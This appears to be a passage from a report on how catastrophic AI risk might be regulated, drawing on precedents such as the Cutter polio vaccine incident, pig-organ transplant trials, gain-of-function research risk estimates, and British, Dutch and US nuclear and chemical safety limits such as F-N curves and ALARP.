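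An AI model may also pose some risk before it has any users. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug that fails in trials usually goes unused and endangers nobody, whereas someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model. They suggest that regulators may need to approve some development work, such as large training runs, as well as releases.

A release is also hard to define. A drug is a particular molecule, but other companies can retrain an AI model for a new purpose or connect it to software tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. If a company divided a release with a 0.1% risk into ten updates, each update might carry only a 0.01% risk and look safer than the original release. The right unit for measuring risk depends on the decision. A regulator deciding about one model needs the risk of that release and everything that follows from it. A government deciding whether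 to permit the industry at all needs the industry's risk over ten years or longer.

Taleb and colleagues argue that people who repeatedly accept even a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin will eventually be ruined, and conclude that any genuine risk of total ruin should count as inevitable. This is true only if the risk stays about the same and people go on taking it indefinitely. If the risk starts at 0.1% and falls by 10% with each release, the total chance of ruin stays below 1% however many releases there are. If it instead rises by 5% with each release because the models become more capable, the total reaches about 93% by the hundredth.

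The 9.5% figure also holds only if the risks of different releases are independent, and they may not be for models built by similar methods. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all frontier models are harmless and a 10% chance that each release carries a 1% risk. The average risk is still 0.1% per release, but the chance of a catastrophe over 100 releases falls to 6.3%. The total risk is therefore uncertain, but it is many times the risk of one release under any of these assumptions except rapid improvement.

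### How much weight should the worst case get?

The economist Martin Weitzman found a serious problem with one method a regulator could use, which is to multiply the deaths from each possible catastrophe by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a catastrophe that kills 1,000 people has a probability of 1%, and each tenfold increase in deaths, up to a billion, reduces the probability by the same factor.

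If the probability falls fivefold at each step, the total is about 1,270 expected deaths, and the billion-death catastrophe accounts for half of them. If it falls twentyfold, the total is about 20, and the largest catastrophe accounts for less than 1%. A regulator could not learn from any record which factor is right, because nobody has observed the larger events.

A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of events falls more slowly than exponentially as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance itself produces fat tails. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so they must estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. Once they allow for the chance that the true spread is much wider than it looks, they must assign a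 considerably higher probability to extreme warming.

Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that extra income is worth more to people as they become poorer. In his model, as futures get worse, the value of an extra unit of income rises faster than the probability of those futures falls. Its expected value is infinite, so people today should give up almost anything to have a little more in a ruined world. This result is called the dismal theorem. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to put a limit on how bad the loss of civilisation could be, much as governments put a money value on preventing one death. The answer depended largely on the limit he chose.

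Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind it than to the technicalities. Those ideas are enough to make AI risk hard to assess. Weitzman could draw on 22 published studies of the climate's sensitivity, and he still called his figures for extreme warming "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". No comparable set of measurements exists for AI catastrophes. An analyst who leaves out the largest catastrophes because the data are poor has in effect assumed that the tail is thin.

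The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a milder conclusion in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that it makes sense to take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians may delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. And a risk with known probabilities differs from an uncertainty without them. The first two reasons correct for errors in judging losses and for poor political incentives, so they don't require anyone to value a death in a catastrophe more than an ordinary one.

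Sunstein also criticizes precaution as a general rule. In *Paralyzing Principle*, he accepts that paying to prevent a small chance of complete disaster can be sensible. But there are risks on all sides, and a rule against every risk would forbid inaction as well as action. For example, refusing to release an AI model might mean going without a medicine it would have helped discover.

Taleb and colleagues think their version avoids this paralysis because they reserve it for harm that could spread across the world and never be undone. They apply it to genetically modified crops, which can spread and breed with wild plants, but not to a small amount of nuclear power, because scientists have studied the dangers of reactors and the damage stays local. Where the rule applies, whoever proposes the action must show that it is safe. They count harm that lasts forever as infinite, so any probability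 of it above zero makes the expected harm infinite, and no benefit can outweigh it.

Asking whether a harm can spread is useful because people can often answer without knowing any probabilities. A virus can spread around the world, but the theft of one hospital's records can't. Treating ruin as an infinite loss is much less useful. If releasing a model and banning it each carry some chance of ruin, both have an infinite expected loss, so comparing expected losses can't show which is better. Even a 1 in a trillion chance of extinction would have the same expected loss as a 1 in 10 chance.

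Carpenter and Ezell warn against this kind of reasoning. They write that regulators need not adopt the most restrictive response just because someone can imagine a disaster that ends the world, and that anyone who imagines it should also consider how people would probably respond. Carpenter adds that assigning an infinite loss to one imagined event could make the risks of AI outweigh any benefit. A very large but finite loss, like the one Weitzman settled on, avoids this problem. It still justifies a lot of precaution, and it lets a regulator prefer the smaller of two chances of disaster.

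### Do equal expected deaths deserve equal weight?

Someone who is risk-neutral about deaths would consider the drug and the AI disaster in the opening example equally bad. If the same million people are at risk in both cases, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from either. Giving extra weight to disasters can also lead to more deaths. Suppose a government can either remove the drug's risk, which prevents ten expected deaths, or halve the chance of the disaster, which prevents five. If it chooses to reduce the disaster risk because disasters are more frightening, it should expect five more people to die.

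This is a good argument when the probabilities are reliable and the deaths are the only loss. A country with long records of plane and car crashes has little reason to spend more to save an air passenger than a driver just because 200 passengers may die together. Regulators of some industries do, however, set stricter limits for larger accidents.

The argument is much weaker when the estimates may be wrong, because only the drug regulator will find out. Suppose that in both cases there is a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the estimate. With the drug, regulators would notice the deaths and might stop sales after about 150, so the expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 150, or 24. With the disaster, there is nothing to notice beforehand, so the expected number is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109. A risk-neutral regulator should therefore worry more about the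 disaster, even though both estimates started at ten deaths. The rule of equal weight still holds, but it has to apply to expected deaths after allowing for errors and the chance to correct them.

Harm may also grow faster than the number of deaths. Hospitals can keep treating other patients if 10,000 people die each year for 100 years, but if a million die in a month, many others may die because doctors are ill and supplies have stopped arriving. Taleb and colleagues argue that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, since a damaged system can recover. A risk-neutral calculation can include these later deaths, but estimates of a disaster's size often leave them out.

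Extinction is the extreme case. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive means 80,000 expected deaths, so by that count alone the risk is 8,000 times as serious as the drug. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom argues that the loss also includes everything humanity could have become, so utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, should make reducing such risks a priority. How much this adds depends on whether failing to bring future people into existence is a loss. Philosophers dispute this, but a regulator who thinks it isn't a loss would still count 80,000 expected deaths.

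## How has medicine handled treatments that could endanger more people than the patient?

A patient who accepts natalizumab's risk of brain infection endangers nobody else. But a child who receives live polio virus by mistake, or an adult whose new pig kidney carries an unknown virus, could infect relatives, neighbours and nurses who never agreed to the treatment. Medical regulators have dealt with such risks since at least the 1950s, first with vaccines and later with animal organs and research on dangerous viruses.

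### The Cutter vaccine infected more than its recipients

Polio paralysed about 21,000 Americans in 1952, and the US government licensed Jonas Salk's vaccine in April 1955 to great public relief. Manufacturers made it by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Cutter Laboratories, a small family firm in California, left live virus in several batches. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that these batches had passed the mandatory safety tests.

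About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine within ten days, and roughly 120,000 of the doses contained live virus, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The vaccinated children also exposed about 100,000 people in their households. In total, 164 people were severely paralysed and ten died. Paul Offit, a paediatrician who wrote a history of the incident, divides them as follows:

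| | Severely paralysed | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated children | 51 | 5 |
| Family and community contacts | 113 | 5 |

More than two-thirds of those paralysed had caught the virus from someone else. There was one case of paralysis for every 730 contaminated doses, but counting only the vaccinated children would give one for every 2,400.

Treanor (2006), reviewing Offit's book *The Cutter Incident*, lists several causes of the contamination, including a process for killing the virus that manufacturers did not completely understand and the way they tested the vaccine. Testing samples is a weak defence against rare contamination. Suppose 1 dose in 1,000 contains live virus and a laboratory tests 500 doses. The chance of finding nothing is 0.999^500, or 61%, and a batch of 100,000 doses would then be released with about 100 containing live virus. By the rule of three, the laboratory would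 have to test about 3,000 doses to have a 95% chance of detecting the contamination.

Doctors noticed the harm quickly. Paralysis began four to ten days after vaccination, usually in the injected arm, which is uncommon in natural polio. Idaho typically had 11 polio cases between April and June, but it had 88 that year. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April at the government's request, about two weeks after vaccination began, but most of the children had already had their injections.

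On 7 May the government suspended polio vaccination nationwide, even with vaccine from companies that had no reported cases, while officials reviewed how each company made it. Vaccination resumed within weeks under stricter rules. Manufacturers had to filter the fluid again during the formaldehyde treatment, because clumps could shield the virus from the chemical. They also had to test larger samples and show that they could kill the virus consistently across batches. A properly made dose protected the child and probably the child's family too, so the vaccine was still worth using, but officials needed to control manufacturing because a single failure there could infect thousands at once.

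### Pig organs: a halt before anyone fell ill

Xenotransplantation means transplanting animal organs, tissues or cells into people. Surgeons hope pig organs can make up for the shortage of human kidneys and hearts, but they cannot sterilise a living kidney with formaldehyde. Godehardt, Rodrigues Costa and Tönjes (2015), in *Review on porcine endogenous retrovirus detection assays*, explain that regulators have to treat living tissue as potentially contaminated, and that its short shelf life leaves little time for tests.

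Breeders can keep most infections out of a herd by isolating the pigs, controlling their feed and screening them. These methods do not work for porcine endogenous retrovirus (PERV), because its genes are part of the pig's own DNA. *PERVading strategies and infectious risk for clinical xenotransplantation* (McGregor, Takeuchi and colleagues, 2018) points out that even delivering piglets by caesarean section does not exclude it.

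In the late 1990s, researchers found that PERV, a pig retrovirus, could pass from pig cells to human cells growing in the same dish. *The potential advantages of transplanting organs from pig to man* describes the resulting fear that the virus might change or become active in a patient, then infect relatives and medical staff, and in the worst case cause an epidemic. This was plausible because HIV, another retrovirus, had reached people from chimpanzees.

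In October 1997 the FDA put all US trials of pig tissue on hold. No patient was known to have caught PERV, and no one knew how likely an epidemic was. Before resuming, companies had to develop sensitive tests for the virus, plan how to screen and follow up patients, and tell patients about the laboratory finding. Unlike in the natalizumab case, the FDA let the trials resume without waiting for an estimate of the infection rate.

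US guidance now recommends monitoring recipients of pig organs for many years or for life, even after surgeons remove the organ, according to *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation*. Hospitals should keep samples from the pig and the patient so they can investigate any unexplained illness later. Before agreeing to the transplant, patients need to know that their close contacts will be monitored and that there are limits on donating. *Infectious Diseases and Clinical Xenotransplantation* adds that patients should learn about the possible risks to their sexual and social partners, though there are few data on these risks.

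Lifelong monitoring conflicts with the usual right to leave a medical trial at any time. *Is There an Ethical Dilemma in Xenotransplantation?* argues that the conflict largely disappears in practice, because transplant patients must take anti-rejection drugs and see doctors for life anyway. This is reasonable for a patient with a working transplant, but less convincing for one whose pig kidney has failed and been removed, and it doesn't apply to the patient's spouse, who needs no such drugs. In *Xenotransplantion*, an interview with four transplant surgeons, Bartley Griffith said that his programme let intimate contacts opt out and that very few did.

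So far the fear has not come true. Robert Montgomery, another of the surgeons, said that more than 200 people had received living pig cells or tissue without a single known transmission of PERV. By the rule of three, that excludes a transmission risk above about 1.5% per recipient, which is not very reassuring if one infected patient could start an epidemic. Many of these people also received only small amounts of tissue, not a whole organ. Screening can miss other viruses. The pig heart that Griffith's team transplanted in January 2022 carried porcine cytomegalovirus, which tests on the pig had missed. Still, *What's Hot and What's New in Xenotransplantation*, a summary of recent conference findings, reports no sign of PERV transmission in animal studies or early transplants in people, and describes infection as no longer a main barrier.

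Two American companies are taking pig kidneys into larger trials. United Therapeutics' trial, EXPAND, had its first transplant in October 2025. It starts with six patients, has safety reviews between stages, and follows all participants for life. In September 2026, eGenesis announced a 33-patient trial called RESTORE, which it expects to begin in 2027. Its pigs are gene-edited to inactivate PERV, but the edits don't remove other pig viruses, including undiscovered ones. Starting EXPAND with six patients limits how many people could bring a new virus into the population before doctors have had a chance to look for it.

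### Virus research: two estimates 40 million times apart

Some researchers alter viruses to learn what might make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. This is often called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. An accident could start a pandemic among people with no connection to the laboratory, so a regulator has no group of patients whose benefits and harms it could compare.

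In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. Earlier that year, government laboratories had reported several serious lapses, including a shipment of live anthrax bacteria that should have been dead. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and tried to estimate the risk for a highly transmissible and deadly influenza virus:

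- US laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, had 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year.
- An infected worker would start uncontrolled spread with a probability of 5% to 60%, which makes the chance of a pandemic about 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year.
- A pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of 7 billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected.

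They concluded that each laboratory-year would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. The published range for deaths in a pandemic, 2 million to 1.4 billion, seems to have an error at the low end. The lowest assumptions give 7 billion × 24% × 1%, or about 17 million deaths, and multiplying that by 0.01% gives roughly the published 2,000. Multiplying 2 million deaths by 0.01% would give only 200.

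Ron Fouchier, who leads research of this kind in Rotterdam, reached a far lower figure in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He began with the same US records but noted that none of the infections involved a virus. He put the infection rate below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year, then reduced it to account for the precautions in his own laboratory, where ten people had access. He calculated that an infection there would spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. That makes the yearly risk from one laboratory about 40 million times lower than in the first estimate.

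Most of the gap comes from six reductions. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed all of them:

| Reason for the reduction | Fouchier divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | Past infection rates already reflect vaccination for many pathogens |
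| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The same applies to prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated, treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if anyone notices the infection in time |
| Quarantine | 100 | Arbitrary, and also depends on noticing in time |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Conflicts with the reason for using ferrets |

Together, these reductions lower the risk by a factor of nearly 3 million. The remaining factor of about 14 comes from excluding the non-viral infections and counting workers instead of laboratories. But Lipsitch and Inglesby applied the rule of three in their reply, and by that rule, 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection are still consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%, only slightly below their original 0.2%.

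Multiplying the reductions also assumes that one precaution still works when another fails. In three accidents at CDC that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite, staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe. Someone infected in the laboratory that received it might have had no vaccine, antiviral drugs or quarantine. If just 1% of infections happened this way, the chance that an average infection would spread would be at least 100 times Fouchier's figure, even with his allowance for ferret-adapted viruses.

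The higher estimate also has problems. Lipsitch and Inglesby acknowledged that the best laboratories have extra safeguards, that a virus which spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, and that fewer than 1% of those infected might die. But their 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels, so the true infection rate at level 3 could be higher. They offered the calculation as an illustration and wanted people without a stake in the research to do a fuller one.

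The US government hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to do that. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites the firm's estimate that accidents in all US research of this kind had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. The upper end of that range is fifty times the lower, but even the lower end is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's figure for his laboratory. The risk also grows with the number of laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that, as of 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated, the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years would be between 1.4% and 13%.

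The two sides also disagreed about benefits. Fouchier argued that nature produces an influenza pandemic about every 30 years, so the next one is much more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory, and the research could help prevent it. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the money could go to safer research, so only the extra benefit over that research should count. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, cite the Nuremberg Code, the 1947 rules on human experiments. They say it permits an experiment that endangers life only if the benefits are large enough and safer methods can't achieve them.

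### A ban without a numerical limit

The US government lifted the 2014 pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14292 again suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. On 20 July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* set out permanent rules.

The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. It bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of them, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might lead to such an outcome needs review by an independent board before it is funded. Scientists whose work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of dangerous research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those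 who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy sets no numerical limit on the chance of an accident or the expected number of deaths. It defines research as having the potential for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect one with a "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. This refers to the likelihood that the pathogen becomes more dangerous, not that it escapes. Officials can therefore apply the ban without deciding whether Fouchier or his critics had the better estimate, but they can't use it to distinguish a very safe laboratory from a careless one.

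CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology considers the ban's categories too broad and would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. The ban also has large gaps. It covers only federally funded research, although the government says it is exploring rules for private work. It still allows researchers to design new biological agents purely on a computer, unless countries or organisations on a US list of concern are involved. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

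The rules are not yet fully in force. Agencies have until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions and until January 2027 to put their own procedures in place. Meanwhile, the 2025 suspension continues, and NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says projects already identified as potentially dangerous remain paused.

### What regulators did when harm could spread

In each of these cases, regulators stopped the activity first and then looked for ways to contain the danger, even when they had no estimate of its probability. They did not rely on counting harm per patient. The Cutter outbreak began with illnesses that doctors could count, but the nationwide suspension also covered companies whose vaccine had made nobody ill. The FDA halted the pig tissue trials because of a laboratory result. Experts tried to calculate deaths across the whole population only in the dispute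 over virus research, and their estimates differed too much to settle it.

Without a benefit to patients, there would have been no reason to resume polio vaccination or allow pig kidney trials. But a patient's willingness to take a risk was no longer enough to justify approval, because other people shared the danger.

A regulator could likewise halt the release of an AI model over a worrying test result, before anyone was harmed. Deciding when to end the halt would be harder. Polio vaccination resumed after manufacturers changed a process they could inspect, and the pig trials resumed once companies could test for a particular virus. Carpenter and Ezell note that specialists often know at least some of the "red flags" for infections that could spread through medicines made from living material.

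## How do nuclear, chemical and aviation regulators limit the risk of rare disasters?

The US policy on dangerous virus research gives no figure for an acceptable chance of an accident, but regulators of reactors, chemical plants and airliners have used such figures for decades. A single accident in these industries, known as major hazards, could kill many people, so their regulators can't wait for disasters to happen and then count them, as drug regulators do with side effects. Instead, engineers calculate in advance how often each kind of accident can be expected to happen, and the regulator compares the result with a limit. Deciding whether to trust the calculated frequencies is a separate problem, and a difficult one in the case of AI.

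### One resident's risk and the whole town's

Suppose a chlorine tank bursts once in 100,000 years on average, and the gas kills everyone living within a kilometre. Each resident then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it in any year. This is the individual risk, and it is the same whether ten people live there or 10,000.

Societal risk is the yearly probability that many people die in one event, stated for each number of deaths. An accident at a chemical tank can kill at most ten people if ten live nearby, but up to 10,000 if 10,000 do, even though the accident is equally likely in both cases.

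A limit on individual risk stops a company from exposing the people next door to far more danger than everyone else. Like drug regulators' counts of harm per patient, it doesn't reflect how many people could be harmed in total. If a developer built 5,000 flats beside a chemical tank, each existing resident's individual risk would stay the same, but an accident could harm many more people. To limit disasters, regulators therefore need to consider societal risk too.

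### Building an F-N curve

An F-N curve is a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. To draw one, engineers list the ways a plant could fail and estimate how often each would happen and how many people it would kill. The figures for this chemical plant are invented:

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Times per million years | Accidents killing N or more, per million years (F) |
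|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe leak | 3 | 500 | 600 |
| Pipe rupture | 20 | 90 | 100 |
| Tank bursts, wind blows away from the town | 50 | 9 | 10 |
| Tank bursts, wind blows towards the town | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Each F in the last column is the sum of the frequencies in its row and all the rows below it. Only one kind of accident kills 1,000 people, so F is 1 per million years. Two kinds kill at least 50, so F is 1 + 9 = 10. Including pipe ruptures raises F to 100, and including leaks raises it to 600.

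On the graph, these four points form a staircase that descends from left to right. It is flat between 51 and 1,000 deaths because only one accident on the list kills more than 50 people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the value by ten. On linear axes, the rare, large accidents would lie too close to the bottom of the graph to see.

Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results gives 4,750 deaths per million years, or about one death every 210 years. About a fifth of that average comes from an accident that will almost certainly not happen during the plant's life. A regulator can easily see this from the curve, but not from the average alone.

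The regulator then draws a limit line on the same graph. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a Dutch university's teaching text, gives the usual formula:

F ≤ C / N^α

On logarithmic axes the line is straight, with a height set by C and a slope of −α. If the slope is −1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if it is −2, a hundred times rarer. TU Delft calls the gentler slope risk-neutral and the steeper one risk-averse, and explains that the steeper one has been chosen because of public aversion to large numbers of deaths. For example, people may regard an explosion that kills 1,000 as worse than 1,000 separate fatal road accidents.

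### Britain: a ceiling and a duty to go below it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates industrial safety in Britain. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended to other industries a framework that it had first published for nuclear power stations in 1988. The framework has three regions:

- Unacceptable risks are too high whatever the benefits. The operator must reduce the risk or stop.
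- Tolerable risks may continue only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The operator must keep reducing the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.
- Broadly acceptable risks are low enough that HSE would not usually demand more, although the operator must make sure that they stay low.

HSE treats an individual's yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. It considers a yearly risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

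HSE calls a risk "tolerable", as distinct from "acceptable", if society as a whole is willing to live with it for the sake of certain benefits and is confident that someone is controlling it properly. Not everyone has to agree, whereas each natalizumab patient could refuse the infusion. People who live near a refinery can avoid its risk only by moving, so the government in effect decides for them. The ceiling on individual risk partly makes up for their lack of choice.

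HSE sets only one numerical limit for societal risk: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE chose this figure after studying Canvey Island, a cluster of refineries and fuel stores on the Thames, and considering what risk society had been willing to tolerate there. Analysts often extend this point into a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. The line is F = 0.01/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. The invented chemical plant would be well within HSE's limit, since its frequency of accidents that kill 50 or more is 1 in 100,000 a year.

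Passing does not end the operator's duty, because ALARP still applies below the ceiling. Suppose that a plant has a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people, and that a new shut-off valve would halve it. Over the plant's remaining 40 years, the valve would prevent

50 × 1/40,000 × 40 = 0.05 deaths on average.

If the government values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve's safety benefit is worth £100,000. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the company should buy the valve only if it costs less than that. Under ALARP, the company must probably buy it even at £200,000, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. At £5 million, it could refuse. Between £200,000 and £5 million, the answer is a matter of judgement, because HSE sets no fixed ratio of cost to benefit. The gross disproportion test comes from a 1949 court case about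 a coal miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed.

Operators of large chemical sites must submit safety reports under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes how inspectors judge whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) when they assess these reports or enforce the law. Inspectors first check that the operator meets its industry's standards of good practice, which HSE expects as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. For example, a company can't leave out a relief valve that similar plants have because it calculates that its tanks are safe enough without one.

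HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, not to tell companies what to do. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry nevertheless uses it widely. This can be a problem if a company treats the ceiling on tolerable risk as a target. If engineers show that a plant is just below the ceiling, HSE need not rule it out, but the engineers still have to consider every improvement that might be reasonably practicable.

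### The Netherlands: a much steeper line

The traditional Dutch guideline for the risk around a chemical plant is F = 0.001/N², where F is the highest acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, starting at ten deaths. A local authority could permit a higher risk if it publicly justified the decision. The Dutch limit on individual risk for people in their homes is 1 in a million a year, a hundred times stricter than the British ceiling.

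For societal risk, the difference between the countries depends on the size of the accident:

| Deaths | British point extended at slope −1 | Dutch guideline | British limit is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 500 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | 10,000 |

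The invented plant meets the British limit for accidents of every size but exceeds the Dutch guideline for accidents that kill ten or more people. Its worst accident would happen once in a million years, which is ten times rarer than the British limit requires but a thousand times more frequent than the Dutch guideline allows. Hong Kong's limit is between the two, at 1 in a million a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The line stops there because the Hong Kong government accepts no risk of a larger accident.

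These figures exaggerate the difference in practice. The British ceiling is the level of risk above which HSE would not tolerate a plant, and under ALARP most plants should be well below it, whereas the Dutch guideline is closer to a planning target. But the two countries would still treat a proposed plant near a town very differently. No experiment could show which is right, because the choice of slope depends on how much worse people think it is for deaths to happen in one accident than in several.

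### What a steep slope implies

One way to judge a slope is to convert it into money. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines*, a presentation to structural engineers, starts by valuing the prevention of one death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of −1, that value stays the same however many people die in the accident. With a slope of −2, it is multiplied by the number of deaths, so each death in an accident that kills 100 people counts as 700 million francs. An accident that kills 1,000 counts as a total loss of 7 trillion francs with a slope of −2, and 7,000 trillion with a slope of −3. Høj points out that the world's yearly output is less than 100 trillion.

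Almost nobody would agree to spend such amounts to prevent one industrial accident. But a large accident can cause harm beyond its immediate deaths, for instance by overwhelming hospitals. Høj recommends estimating these further consequences directly instead of leaving them implicit in the slope. This seems right where someone can estimate them. It also makes the disagreement easier to resolve, because engineers can investigate whether a hospital would run out of beds but not whether the slope should be −1 or −2.

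In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the US nuclear regulator, proposed a less extreme way to give large accidents extra weight. Its formula raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 separate deaths, compared with a million under a slope of −2.

With a slope of −1, the line puts no limit on total expected deaths unless there is a largest possible accident. Expected deaths per year equal the sum of F over every value of N, since an accident that kills three people is counted once at N = 1, once at N = 2 and once at N = 3. If a plant's curve followed the line F = 0.01/N exactly, accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people would contribute about as many expected deaths as those that kill 10 to 100, and so would each tenfold range above them. With a slope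 of −2, each range would contribute a tenth as much as the one before. The population near a chemical plant limits how many people an accident there can kill, but for a hazard that could spread across the world, the regulator would have to decide how far the line continues.

### US reactors: a goal for the neighbours and goals for the plant

For its first two decades, the US nuclear industry had no numerical safety goal. Regulators required cautious designs and several layers of protection but, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paper *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, did not directly address "how safe is safe enough?" They also had no way to calculate an answer until a large government study of reactor accidents appeared in 1975. In 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and official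 investigators recommended that the NRC state its safety philosophy more clearly.

The NRC adopted its goals in 1986. Two of them are numerical, and they compare the risk from a nuclear plant with the risks that its neighbours already face:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
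- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has since endorsed converts these into yearly chances of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 respectively.

Both objectives limit individual risk, as the advisory committee pointed out about the cancer objective in 1985. That objective does not depend on how many people live near the plant, so a reactor outside New York and one in a desert could both meet it, although an accident near New York would expose far more people. The 1986 policy also has a goal for societal risk, but without a numerical limit. Under that goal, the risk from nuclear power should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The NRC also encourages companies to build reactors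 away from cities.

General Atomics, a reactor company, proposed two American F-N lines in 1981. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, one line would have permitted accidents that caused 100 later cancer deaths, and the other only 0.1. The company described the lines as different policies on risk, and the thousandfold gap between them shows how little engineering could do to settle the choice.

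The health objectives are hard to use in everyday decisions, because checking them means predicting where the wind would carry radioactive material and how quickly people would leave. So the NRC also uses figures that describe the plant itself. Reference works sometimes disagree about these figures, mainly because they confuse two kinds of release:

| Event | Guideline, per reactor each year | Status |
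|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 | In use since about 1990 as a benchmark |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in 1 million | Proposed in 1986, but the NRC stopped trying to define "large" in 1993 |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 | In use since the late 1990s |

The NRC gave up on defining a large release because its staff found that, with a frequency limit of 1 in a million, any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. A large early release happens before people nearby have had time to leave, so some could die quickly. The staff chose a limit of 1 in 100,000 for these releases because existing reactor studies suggested that this would be enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths.

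The NRC uses these numbers to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and whether a proposed change at a plant is acceptable. They are not legal limits on a reactor, because the Commission decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain for licensing requirements. If a plant's estimated frequency of core damage is already above 1 in 10,000, for example, the NRC expects the owner to propose only changes that don't increase it.

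The figures also apply to each reactor separately. If 100 reactors each have exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage a year, the country should expect such damage about once a century. An industry group that proposed the same figure in 1981 considered this total and wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to be decades apart.

When the NRC issued a trial version of its safety goals in 1983, it excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because it saw no basis for measuring those risks. It said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. The goals therefore set no numerical limit on the risk of deliberate harm, which is half of the concern about AI, even though the nuclear industry had worked harder than any other to quantify its risks.

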